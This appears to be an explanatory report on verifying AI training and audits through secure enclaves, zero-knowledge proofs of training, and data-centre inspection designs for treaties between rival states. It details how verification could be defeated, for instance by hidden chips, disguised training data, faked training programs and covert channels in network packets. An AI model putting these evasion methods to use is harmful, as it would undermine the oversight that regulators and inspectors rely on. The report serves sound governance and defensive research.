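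Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, includes a configuration file in the measurement. A small program that runs first enforces the file's settings and obtains the GPU's attestation. These steps cover the starting state, but an attacker who later finds a flaw in the operating system could still change the software while it runs. To reduce this risk, designers also remove every component the job doesn't need.

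Attestations identify the version of the chip's built-in software, so a verifier can reject versions with published weaknesses. The key server must also reject old enclave programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could otherwise start a retired program with a known flaw, pass the attestation check and receive the keys to the weights.

### Tests that are themselves wrong

Bicakci points out that attestation can show that the declared model processed the declared input, but "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct". For example, KNOX uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. Its signed record shows the model's verdict, but a regulator would still have to establish separately how often such verdicts are right.

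The usual way to find mistakes in code is to publish it for anyone to inspect. Attestable Audits can do this for the enclave's own program but not for the tests, which the auditor shares only with the regulator so that developers cannot prepare for them. The regulator's review is therefore the only outside check on the tests' quality. An auditor could publish the test code and keep only the questions secret, so that outsiders could at least check the scoring.

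A developer might also fear that secret test code would leak the weights. Publishing only a single score limits this risk. A count of correct answers out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most nine bits of information, while the compressed model contains about 32 billion bits. The enclave's public program has to enforce the score's format, because a score with thousands of decimal places could carry far more information.

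The operator of the machine controls the enclave's connection to the outside world, so it could block the publication of a bad result and try again with another model. Schnabl and colleagues exclude such deliberate interruptions from their analysis. However, their enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives the model, so the log would show an audit that began but has no published result. A regulator could require an explanation for each such audit.

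### Trust in the chip maker

All of this depends on the keys that the manufacturer puts into its chips or certifies. Someone who obtained a manufacturer's certifying key could sign false attestations for any program, without owning a chip. Verification also depends on the manufacturer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, describes a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. The verifier checks with one Nvidia service whether any certificate has been withdrawn and gets the expected measurements from another.

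Amazon designs the Nitro system that the Attestable Audits prototype uses, signs its attestations and rents out the machines, so the prototype would be a poor way to audit Amazon. Using Intel, AMD or Nvidia chips in Amazon's data centres would separate the chip maker from the cloud provider, though a foreign regulator might still worry that the American government could pressure those companies.

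Schnabl and colleagues propose repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on the attestation they trust. Forging the result would then require corrupting several companies. But each extra enclave receives the model and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could leak both. Gloria Z hopes that open chip designs will eventually let outsiders check more of the hardware, but thinks the need to trust the manufacturer's handling of keys will be the hardest part to remove.

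Customers can weaken the protection by leaving the decryption keys with their cloud provider. A key server is supposed to release a key only to an enclave with the right measurement, but anyone who can edit the release policy can give themselves access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore discuss running the key server on the model owner's machines or inside the enclave, though both are harder to build.

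Researchers with physical access to the machines have also defeated the protections of current enclaves. Chip makers generally respond that their products do not promise to prevent such attacks, and that data centres should keep intruders away from the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, aims only to make reading an enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack". RAND's guide is less careful, repeating a company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

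Schnabl and colleagues count physical attackers among the threats and rely on memory encryption to stop them, while PAL*M and KNOX exclude physical attacks. In a cloud, the risk depends on who is being audited. A customer never touches the machines, so physical attacks matter little unless the provider helps. If the provider is being audited for models it trains itself, an attestation is much weaker evidence, because the machines are in the provider's own building.

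## Zero-knowledge proofs about training data and code: ZkAudit and its successors

An audit inside an enclave is only as reliable as the chip and its manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead, letting a developer prove that a statement about hidden files is true while revealing nothing else about them. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, which uses such proofs to check how a developer trained a model and what the training data contained.

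### A small example

Suppose Anna is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. Ben wants to convince her that the colours differ, without telling her which ball is red. Anna puts both balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, Ben is right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

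Anna is now convinced, but she has learned nothing else. Ben only told her whether she had swapped the balls, which she already knew.

Proofs about AI models also rely on random challenges that a dishonest developer would almost certainly fail. The developer usually generates these challenges by hashing its own commitments, whose hash it can't predict in advance. It then publishes a short file that anyone can check later without a live exchange.

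### How a training step becomes equations

The developer first has to write the training computation as equations between whole numbers. Suppose the program must lower a weight of 0.500 by the learning rate, 0.1, times a gradient of 0.034. ZkAudit turns decimals into whole numbers by multiplying them by a scale factor. With a factor of 1,000, the three numbers become 500, 100 and 34, and the update has three steps:

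1. Multiply the learning rate by the gradient: 100 × 34 = 3,400.
2. Divide by the scale factor and round: 3,400 ÷ 1,000 = 3.4, which rounds to 3.
3. Subtract: 500 − 3 = 497, so the new weight is 0.497.

The multiplication and the subtraction are already equations. The rounding is harder to express, because proof systems have no ordinary division. The developer therefore supplies the rounded result *b* and a remainder *r* that satisfy

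2 × 3,400 + 1,000 = 2 × 1,000 × *b* + *r*, with *r* between 0 and 1,999.

The left side is 7,800, so *b* = 3 works, with a remainder of 1,800. Falsely claiming 4 would require a remainder of −200, and claiming 2 would require 3,800, both outside the allowed range. A public table of allowed values enforces the range, and similar tables handle functions such as exponentials. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues always rounded down instead of rounding carefully, the accuracy of three image classifiers fell by about 10 or 11 percentage points.

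A real training step repeats such equations for every weight and every intermediate result. The developer arranges these numbers in a grid, turns them into polynomials and commits to the polynomials. The checker then tests whether the equations hold at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most, and the checker chooses from about 10⁷⁶ points, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values it discloses at that point reveal nothing about the weights.

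### ZkAudit's two stages

The first stage covers training:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to each training record, in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the records. This stops the developer from choosing an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. For each batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed records.
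4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, an auditor sends a program that takes the data and weights and returns an answer. The developer runs it on the hidden files and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the committed files.

Unlike a replay, the proof shows the auditor no files. It also needs no tolerance for rounding differences, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every chip. But the developer has to train the model in that arithmetic.

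### Counting banned records

Suppose a regulator wants to know how many training records appear on a banned list. In a small example, each record is a single number, the banned numbers are 4 and 9, and the hidden dataset is 7, 9 and 2.

For each record, the function subtracts each banned number and multiplies the results. This gives a product *P* that is zero only if the record is on the list:

| Record | Product *P* | Match *m* |
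|---|---|---|
| 7 | (7 − 4) × (7 − 9) = −6 | 0 |
| 9 | (9 − 4) × (9 − 9) = 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (2 − 4) × (2 − 9) = 14 | 0 |

The developer must also prove that it filled in the last column honestly. It can do this with two equations, *m* × *P* = 0 and *m* = 1 − *P* × *z*, where *z* is any number the developer chooses. If a record is not on the list, *P* is not zero, so the first equation forces *m* to be 0, and the developer satisfies the second by choosing *z* = 1 ÷ *P*. If the record is on the list, *P* is zero and the second equation forces *m* to be 1. The developer then adds up the last column and publishes the total, which is 1.

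The auditor learns that one record matches, but not which one, and nothing about the contents of the other two. The published commitments do reveal that there are three records. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and the number of proofs gives a rough idea of how long training lasted.

The developer sees the banned list because it has to run the function. Unlike an enclave, ZkAudit cannot keep an auditor's tests secret from the developer. A regulator with a confidential list of dangerous sequences could supply hashes instead, so that a developer would recognise only sequences it already had or could guess.

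If the developer published plain hashes of its records, a newspaper could also hash its own articles and look for matches, without any audit. The developer can prevent this by adding a random string to each record before hashing it, as it would for a short file of hyperparameters.

Changing one letter or pixel is also enough to evade exact matching. For their copyright audit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues instead compared features, lists of numbers that describe what an image looks like. The developer proves that no training image has features close to those of the copyright holder's image. The proof cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs.

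### What the proofs cost in 2024

The models ZkAudit handled were small even for 2024. They were a simple film recommender and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights at full size.

Proving one training step on a single image took between 48 and 328 seconds with the full-size classifier, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The proof was 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check. At the highest precision, proving one pass through the 1,020 flower photographs would take about 93 hours and cost $120 at the rental price the researchers used. The cheapest proof of a complete fine-tuning run that came within 1 per cent of normal accuracy cost $282. On three image datasets, the whole-number arithmetic lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

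The cost of an audit depends on what it checks and how accurate the answer must be. Checking whether the recommender had pushed a film down its rankings cost $0.42 for an answer accurate to within 5 per cent and $10.59 for one within 1 per cent. Auditing how recommendations would change if the inputs changed cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove training twice.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes another system from that year, Kaizen, which proves training one step at a time without fixing the number of steps in advance. Proving each step took about 15 minutes for an image model with roughly 10 million weights.

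### Proofs for language models

Fine-tuning is the easiest kind of language-model training to prove, because developers often leave the original model unchanged and train only small add-on matrices, called adapters. The proof then covers far fewer changing weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proves each step of such a run and combines the proofs into a single file of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

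Proving a training step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on passages of 2,048 tokens. One of the datasets has 200,000 examples, or 3,125 steps at 64 examples per step. If each timed step covers a full batch, proving one pass over it one step at a time would take 15 to 27 hours.

Their system also controls the mixture of data. Before training, the developer labels each record with its source, licence and category, and commits to the labels along with the data. A rule can then cap the number of records from each category that a run uses per pass, and the proof shows that the run stayed within the caps without revealing which records it used. This is useful for checking whether a customer trained mainly on protein sequences, because the caps apply to the records used in training rather than those in storage.

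However, the proof does not show that the labels are true. If a developer labelled protein sequences as ordinary text, they would not count towards the protein ceiling. A better check would run a public classifier on the records inside the proof, but this would take more computation.

Proofs of training often reveal the code and hyperparameters. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public checking program effectively encodes the training process, which is often a trade secret. For example, Akgül and colleagues' system makes the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule public.

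### Where the cost goes

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six programs that generate proofs. One of them, VeriLoRA, proves adapter training on models of up to 13 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one training step took 38 seconds on 64 tokens and 253 seconds on 2,048, which is 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself. The 13-billion version took 327 seconds on 2,048 tokens and did not fit on a chip with 40 gigabytes of memory.

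Akgül and colleagues' times are about a tenth of these, but the figures are hard to compare because Xia and colleagues list the size of Akgül and colleagues' model as unreported.

Part of the overhead comes from translating the model into the proof's arithmetic, which uses much larger numbers than AI chips normally handle, and from committing to every intermediate result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the work tied to the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the time to prove the intermediate results grew from 6 to 55 seconds as the text got longer.

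No single part of proving took up most of the time in every program, so faster hardware for one part often helps less than expected. One design made a major part of proving eight times as fast, but the whole only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Xia and colleagues made four improvements to another program, but its total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

Proving times have fallen much faster for inference. In 2024 it took about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The company Attestable has since reported proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100, which is about 20 times as fast on a model more than twice the size.

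### Proving one property instead of every step

A developer can save work by proving only one fact about a run. VeriDP, for example, proves that each step of training with differential privacy limited every example's influence on the model and added random noise, without proving the rest of the arithmetic. Proving took between 0.34 and 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million parameters. This time still grows with the length of the run, and at those rates one pass through 50,000 examples would take between 5 and 118 hours.

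The cost does not grow if the proof covers only the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of a model's loss on texts the auditor picks. The auditor announces the measure and the acceptable range, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove |
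|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Every training step | About 3.5 million parameters | 48–328 seconds per image |
| VeriLoRA | Every adapter-training step | 13 billion | 95 seconds per step at 512 tokens |
| VeriDP | The privacy limit and noise in every step | 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per example |
| zkLLMPoT | The loss of one finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds per 512 tokens |

The last figure covers only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer, but the difference is still large. At 512 tokens a step, proving 10,000 steps of adapter training on a 13-billion-parameter model would take 11 days on one chip, while proving the model's loss on 100 passages would take less than four hours.

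Xia and colleagues describe a compromise in which the prover commits to everything during training and proves only a random sample of steps afterwards. Proving 300 of the 10,000 steps would take about eight hours and would be as likely to catch a false step as replaying 300 segments.

The proof that takes the least computation also establishes the least. If the auditor's texts were protein sequences, a low loss would show that the model had learned to predict proteins, but not that proteins made up most of its training data. It also wouldn't show that the developer had trained the model rather than downloaded it.

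### Large training runs

None of these systems comes close to handling the training of a leading model from scratch. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, outlines a way to do so. During training, the chips would hash intermediate results, and devices on the network would record traffic between servers so that the developer could not invent a run. An auditor would later pick a step, and the developer would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen numbers in the results were correct. If 1 per cent of the numbers in the results were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error less than once in 10²⁰ attempts.

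The proof would follow the chips' own rounding rules, so developers could train in their usual arithmetic. It would also keep the architecture and hyperparameters private. The developer would commit to a hash of its training recipe, and a public program would check the run against the hidden recipe. The proof could include, from the start, limits on the total number of operations or on the share of data that a public classifier flags.

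Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that a prototype is about three years away. They say nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a model with a million parameters or more. Kaizen seems to be a counterexample, unless they mean only proofs that follow the chips' own arithmetic. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or activating only some of a model's parameters at a time, and many leading models use both.

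Other designers are more cautious about zero-knowledge proofs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning sampled work on isolated machines, with the proofs as a "plan B" if they mature.

### How much trust remains

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call their audits "trustless", meaning that nobody has to trust an auditor with the files or a chip maker with its keys. This is an improvement, but the audits still require some trust.

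ZkAudit's proofs depend on public numbers that more than 75 participants generated together from secret random values. Anyone who knew all the secrets could forge proofs, but the system is secure if at least one participant was honest. According to the ZkAudit paper, a developer can avoid this setup by using a different commitment method, but the proofs are larger.

The software can also contain errors. Xia and colleagues found that their reworked version of one public program accepted a proof even after someone changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. They also warn that a developer can choose weights that make a large model do only the work of a much smaller one and still produce a valid proof.

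The machine that generates the proof handles the data and weights in readable form, so the proof hides them from the auditor but not from a cloud provider that controls the machine. A customer that distrusts the provider would have to generate the proof on its own machines or in an enclave.

A larger gap is that a proof ties the model to the committed records but does not show whether the developer obtained them lawfully, altered them first or invented them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data, and propose adding separate proofs that the developer retrieved and prepared the data correctly. Akgül and colleagues have the developer register a list of sources and licences before training, which prevents later changes but does not ensure that the list is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger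 remedy, in which a patient could pass on a medical record with a proof that it came from the hospital's website, without the hospital changing anything. The proof would still not show that the record was correct.

A proof about one model also doesn't show whether the developer trained another elsewhere, and neither do replays or attestations. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a property that inference has and the training of leading models lacks, so inspectors could check a data centre for it without seeing any secrets. That could rule out a large hidden training run, but only in data centres the inspectors knew about.

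### Audits that need human judgement

It is easy to write equations that check for sequences on a banned list, but harder to write ones that check whether a sequence is dangerous, because judging an unfamiliar sequence may take an expert or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proved that no method can make every check of this kind zero-knowledge.

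The proof uses a table of random entries in which each row stands for a possible secret, such as a molecule, and each column for a test. The developer claims to know a row that passes every test. A checker who never looks at that row cannot tell an honest developer from one who invented the results, but a checker who does look must request that specific row and so learns the secret. Similarly, a business partner who sends a secret molecule to a laboratory must reveal its structure.

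Chiesa and colleagues also propose a solution in which the laboratory signs each result, so the developer can prove that it holds a valid signature for the hidden molecule without showing the molecule to the checker. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and everyone must trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. ZkAudit avoids the problem by covering only audits that a computer can carry out by itself, so the auditor and developer must first agree on an exact function, including how similar two images must be to count as a copy.

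### What repeated answers reveal

Each ZkAudit proof reveals nothing beyond its answer, but an auditor can learn more by combining the answers from several audits. Suppose an auditor asks how many records match a list of 1,024 suspected documents, and the answer is one. The auditor can then ask about half the list, then half of whichever half contains the match, and after ten more audits will know which document the developer used.

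A single question can reveal that a patient is in the dataset, if the list contains only that patient's record and the count is one. Liang and colleagues deliberately offer a similar test, in which an unusually low loss on one passage suggests that the model memorised it.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that a developer can refuse an audit that would directly reveal its data. They do not discuss how much a series of harmless-looking answers might reveal together. Akgül and colleagues propose disclosing only aggregate figures, such as the share of medical examples in a training pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer prove that a number is below a limit without disclosing the number. Both proposals make each answer reveal less, but an auditor who could keep changing the category or the limit would still learn more each time.

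Capping the number of questions would give firmer protection, as would adding a little random noise to each count, with a proof that the developer generated the noise honestly. A rule that relied on these audits would itself need to set the permitted questions and the cap, because a developer free to refuse any question could refuse the one that would expose a breach.

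## Inspection between rival states: two 2025 designs for data centres

An inspector can rely on a cloud provider's records only if the provider isn't helping to hide something. If two rival states agreed to limit the training of AI models, each would have to assume that the other's developers, cloud companies, chip makers and government might work together to break the agreement. The inspectors would represent a foreign power, and no state would willingly show them a leading model's code, data or hyperparameters.

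Two teams published designs for inspections between rival states in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative deliberately assumed difficult conditions, including secret military and intelligence work with AI that a treaty might still have to cover. Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute contributed to both designs, so they are not fully independent.

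### Four questions for the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, asks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapted this into four questions. The first two match the tests of accuracy and policy adherence, and the other two split completeness into known and hidden data centres:

- Did the declared job really produce the declared model or output?
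- Do the declared model, data and code obey the rule?
- Did any known data centre do undeclared work?
- Does the state have data centres that it has not declared?

A violator will exploit whichever of the four questions the inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is about as strong as its weakest answer. Baker and colleagues limit all four to "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of leading chips running for several months.

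If a cloud customer breaks the rule, the inspectors also have to decide whether the provider or the state was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably have noticed. Failure to report would count as a sign of complicity.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or "layers", of answering the questions. The times for hardware in the table are the Oxford team's estimates.

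| Layer | What it observes | What stays secret | What it still needs | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that each chip runs | Everything except the result of an agreed test | More secure chips, perhaps replacing existing ones | Several years for new features |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | The samples, if only jointly secured machines read them | Taps, and software that can recognise a job from its traffic | Perhaps months for the devices |
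| Physical sensors | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Code and data, except during replays in a guarded cluster | Meters, sealed enclosures and the guarded cluster | Perhaps months for the devices |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees choose to report | Anything outside the agreed topics | Safe meeting places, rules and rewards | Little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between employees' answers | Anything outside the agreed questions | Access to the right employees | Little preparation |
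| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can discover | Nothing by agreement | Nothing new, for states with strong agencies | Already in use |

With the chip features, each chip would run only approved built-in software, which would sign a certificate, much like an attestation, for every job. The chip would also keep a running count of certificates in storage that the owner cannot change, so that inspectors could tell if the owner had deleted one. If the count were 412 and the owner supplied 411 certificates, the inspectors would know that one job was missing.

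This would give the clearest view of a chip's work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken chips' security features. Intel reported that 55 flaws were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

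Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission, which would make a hidden data centre useless. But whoever issued the permissions could shut down a rival's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could issue them from its own chips while the inspectors watched the connection.

Network taps avoid having to trust the AI chips. The fastest links, between neighbouring chips, carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Links between servers are slower, but at 100 gigabytes a second a single tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would keep only random samples. If the traffic is encrypted, the owner must also give the keys to the machines that analyse it. Nobody has yet solved the main software problem, which is to prove from such samples that a cluster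 ran only the declared program.

Inspectors would use physical sensors, which cannot read code, to estimate how much work the chips did, and would replay samples of the declared jobs to check that those jobs were real. If the declared work is too small to explain the total, the declaration is incomplete. This is hard to judge because an AI chip can achieve anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its top speed, depending on the job and the programmers' skill.

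The staff-based layers work because it is hard to keep a large group silent. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors from outside Microsoft, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues propose that the state send all the relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell who had talked. There, employees could compare the state's declaration with what they knew. A small, loyal and closely watched team could still defeat the arrangement, and such teams become easier to assemble as AI takes over more of the engineering.

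Better lie detectors would strengthen the interviews, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Small states without strong agencies could rely on the great powers to watch each other.

### Enclosures that both sides can check

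The Oxford team's design would treat the AI chips as untrusted and surround them with simpler equipment that both sides can examine. This is because a leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and the only known way to examine them all is to strip off one layer at a time, which destroys the chip. There is also no known way to prove that the next chip is identical.

This boundary, or enclosure, could surround a pod (dozens to hundreds of chips that work together), a shipping container or a whole data centre. If country A owned the data centre and country B inspected it, the arrangement would work roughly as follows:

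1. Engineers from both countries check the building, the wiring and the equipment against an agreed plan.
2. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering, without being able to see the computations. B's inspectors return for random checks and when A replaces parts.
3. Network equipment at the boundary hashes everything that enters or leaves. B receives the hashes, and A keeps the full data.
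4. If the countries can't agree on one device for this, each installs its own. Both devices should produce identical hashes, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong.
5. When B wants to check a job, A sends the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected. The hashes show whether A has sent the original data.

The boundary equipment does not need the fastest chips, so the countries could use older chips simple enough to examine without damaging them, or manufacture the parts together in an older factory. They would also read each other's code, except for secret test questions and similar material. The Oxford team recommends publishing as much of the design as possible and paying outsiders who find flaws.

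For a training run, the enclosure could also encrypt the finished model with one key from each country. A could not use its new model until the checks were complete and B released its key. That would give A a strong reason to cooperate, but it would let B block A from using an expensive model during a political dispute.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips in A's data centre, but the neutral centre is harder to arrange. The Oxford team would use trusted execution environments in the neutral centre, so at least one country might have to rely on a foreign chip maker. Joint guards and a sealed network would make it hard for a rigged chip to send out secrets, but would not stop it from reporting a false result. Repeating the test on chips from several makers, as Schnabl and colleagues proposed for audits, would reduce that risk.

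### Where code, data and hyperparameters are exposed

Both designs require a state to declare its code and hyperparameters, along with its training data and weights. Declaring them here means committing to them and opening them only under agreed conditions.

| Place | Who or what can read the contents | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's data centre | The owner | Until the check is over; Baker and colleagues suggest perhaps days for users' data |
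| Boundary equipment | The device that computes the hashes | While the data pass through |
| Neutral data centre or guarded cluster | The agreed test program | During the test; the Oxford team then wants proof of deletion |
| Supervised computer for staff | Employees, for the parts related to their own work | One visit |
| Escalated investigation | Eventually the inspectors themselves | Until they settle the question |

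Baker and colleagues describe a guarded cluster in which each side controls the safeguards it relies on. The inspectors supply and run the machines, so they can trust the results. The owner controls the room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and monitors the one permitted connection. In the strictest version, the only information allowed out is a yes-or-no answer.

Some questions may need the judgement of a human auditor, who could follow up a strange result but might also remember secrets. Baker and colleagues mention physically isolating volunteer auditors, and also consider AI auditors, whose memory the two sides could erase afterwards.

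Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, an unclear result from the automatic checks would lead first to a request for clarification and then to a closer investigation. The inspected state might then allow the tests to release more information or, later, let the inspectors read its code. Reading the code would end confidentiality, so a state that signed the treaty would want to know exactly what could trigger that step.

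A secure test can also give a wrong answer about files designed to fool it. For example, a state might submit a "training program" that copies finished weights hidden in the data instead of learning them. Baker and colleagues would require the program to have separate parts for measuring the model's errors, working out the changes to the weights and applying them. Inspectors could then replace the middle part with their own version and check whether the result stayed the same.

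A state could also disguise its training data. If a rule limited training on protein sequences, the state could encode them to look like ordinary text. Inspectors could compare token frequencies with those in normal writing, or have an AI model check samples for anything odd. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would rule out every false declaration.

### Finding 1 per cent of the chips

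The hardest part of the third question is a small secret run inside a large, declared data centre. Suppose a state, like the company in Gloria Z's example, holds back 100 of its 10,000 declared chips, each performing up to 10¹⁵ operations a second. At top speed, those 100 chips would take 116 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. At a more realistic 34 per cent of top speed, they would take 340 days, but the state could shorten that by also using 1 per cent of the chips in other data centres.

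The state then has to explain what the 100 chips were doing, and it might say they were idle or broken. AI chips fail often, so the Oxford team warns that losing contact with some of them proves little. If the state were lying, a power meter on each server would reveal it, because a broken chip does not draw power for four months.

The state could tell a better lie by claiming that all 10,000 chips worked on declared jobs. To test this claim, the inspectors estimate how fast the chips could have done those jobs. Suppose they assume that the best achievable speed is 50 per cent of the theoretical maximum, but the state's engineers have secretly reached 55 per cent. The engineers can then finish the declared work on 9,091 chips and use the other 909 for undeclared work. In 116 days, those 909 chips can perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit.

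To notice 100 missing chips, the inspectors would need to know the best possible speed to within half a percentage point. Baker and colleagues mention that the chips' output varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3, so the secret run would be no larger than an ordinary daily fluctuation. Comparing each chip's detailed power pattern with that of the declared job might narrow the margin, unless the state could compress a job while keeping the same pattern.

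A run this small is well below Baker and colleagues' large-scale threshold, and they do not claim that sensors could find it. They expect sensors to miss small uses of powerful models because these fall within the margin of error, and staff-based checks to miss them because few people need to know about them. The same reasoning applies to a small training run. They think only the chip features and the network taps might work at this scale.

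With certificates from every chip, the secret run would leave about 278,000 of the 27.8 million chip-hours matching no declared job. With a tap on every server, the data exchanged between the 100 chips would also match no declared job. If inspectors could recognise such traffic, checking about 300 random servers would probably find some, by the same arithmetic as for replays. A tap only at the edge of the building would miss it. The layers that might catch the missing 1 per cent therefore depend on more secure chips, which are not yet available, or on the software problem, which is still unsolved.

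All these checks depend on the 100 chips being in a declared building. To find chips elsewhere, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of them from factory to destruction. If a state had hidden 100 of its million chips, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the state could say that it had lost that one.

### Stopping the results from leaving

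Inspectors might not need to see a secret run if its owner could never take the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, build on both 2025 designs with a device that sits between a data centre and the outside world. It would work on traffic to and from a service that answers customers' requests:

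1. The device rewrites the parts of each data packet where the owner could hide a message, such as spare fields in its header and the exact moment of sending.
2. It hashes the rest and sends the hashes to the inspectors along an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter copies the light in that fibre to the owner, who can confirm that only the expected hashes are leaving.
4. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the owner supplies the original data to a secure cluster for replay.

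Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connection. If the owner chose their values, it could hide data in them, so the two sides generate the values jointly and neither controls the result. The design does not require a processor that both sides trust.

The method works best against the theft of a whole model. At a hypothetical leak rate of one kilobyte a second, stealing a 70-gigabyte model would take more than two years, but a short, valuable result, such as a few pages of code for a cyberattack, would leak in seconds. An AI's answers also contain some randomness, and if a replay can't reproduce them exactly, the owner can hide messages in the differences. Baker and colleagues list six causes of these differences, including rounding and the way a server groups requests, and think that engineers could remove all of them.

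The device does not stop the secret job from running. Its designers assume that somebody else guards the building against hidden cables and radios, and they leave undeclared data centres out of scope.

### Where the two teams disagree

The teams differ most over how much to rely on staff. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. The Oxford team thinks staff-based checks are too unreliable, and too great a security risk, to support an agreement alone, but values them as a supplement that states could set up quickly. The Oxford view seems better suited to a state that punishes informants, while Baker and colleagues have the stronger case for the next few years, when few other checks will be ready.

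The two designs also differ on whether to inspect small clusters. Baker and colleagues ignore them partly because 100 high-end gaming chips can match the computing power of 33 H100s, so a low threshold would cover consumer hardware. The Oxford team assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. If that is right, Baker and colleagues' design would leave the larger gap in inspection coverage, although it counts scattered chips under one owner as a single cluster.

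The two teams also differ in their confidence in today's chips. The Oxford team sees existing trusted execution environments as one of two main routes, and possibly a quick way to start. Baker and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that nobody can repair. The Oxford team shares some of this worry, and says that no civilian AI data centre is believed able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. It would add a separate system of network hashes, so that a cheat would have to defeat both.

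The Oxford team was probably too pessimistic when it wrote in 2025 that even detailed power readings could not reliably identify the kind of work a chip was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp have since used a power probe to distinguish training from inference on one type of chip, though this is still far from establishing that a particular declared job ran.

Both teams list problems they cannot solve. The Oxford team says that AI systems that use online tools may create unsolvable verification problems, because data can flow in and out through those tools. It also expects detailed rules for AI weapons to stay very hard to verify even after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that checks of this kind could concentrate power in whoever runs them.

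### What exists so far

Parts of these designs exist, but the complete systems are still proposals. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, and Gargiulo and Kulp have tested a power sensor in a laboratory. These tests took place among cooperating partners or on a researcher's own equipment, so they did not have to withstand a government trying to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues offer a specification for their gateway and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

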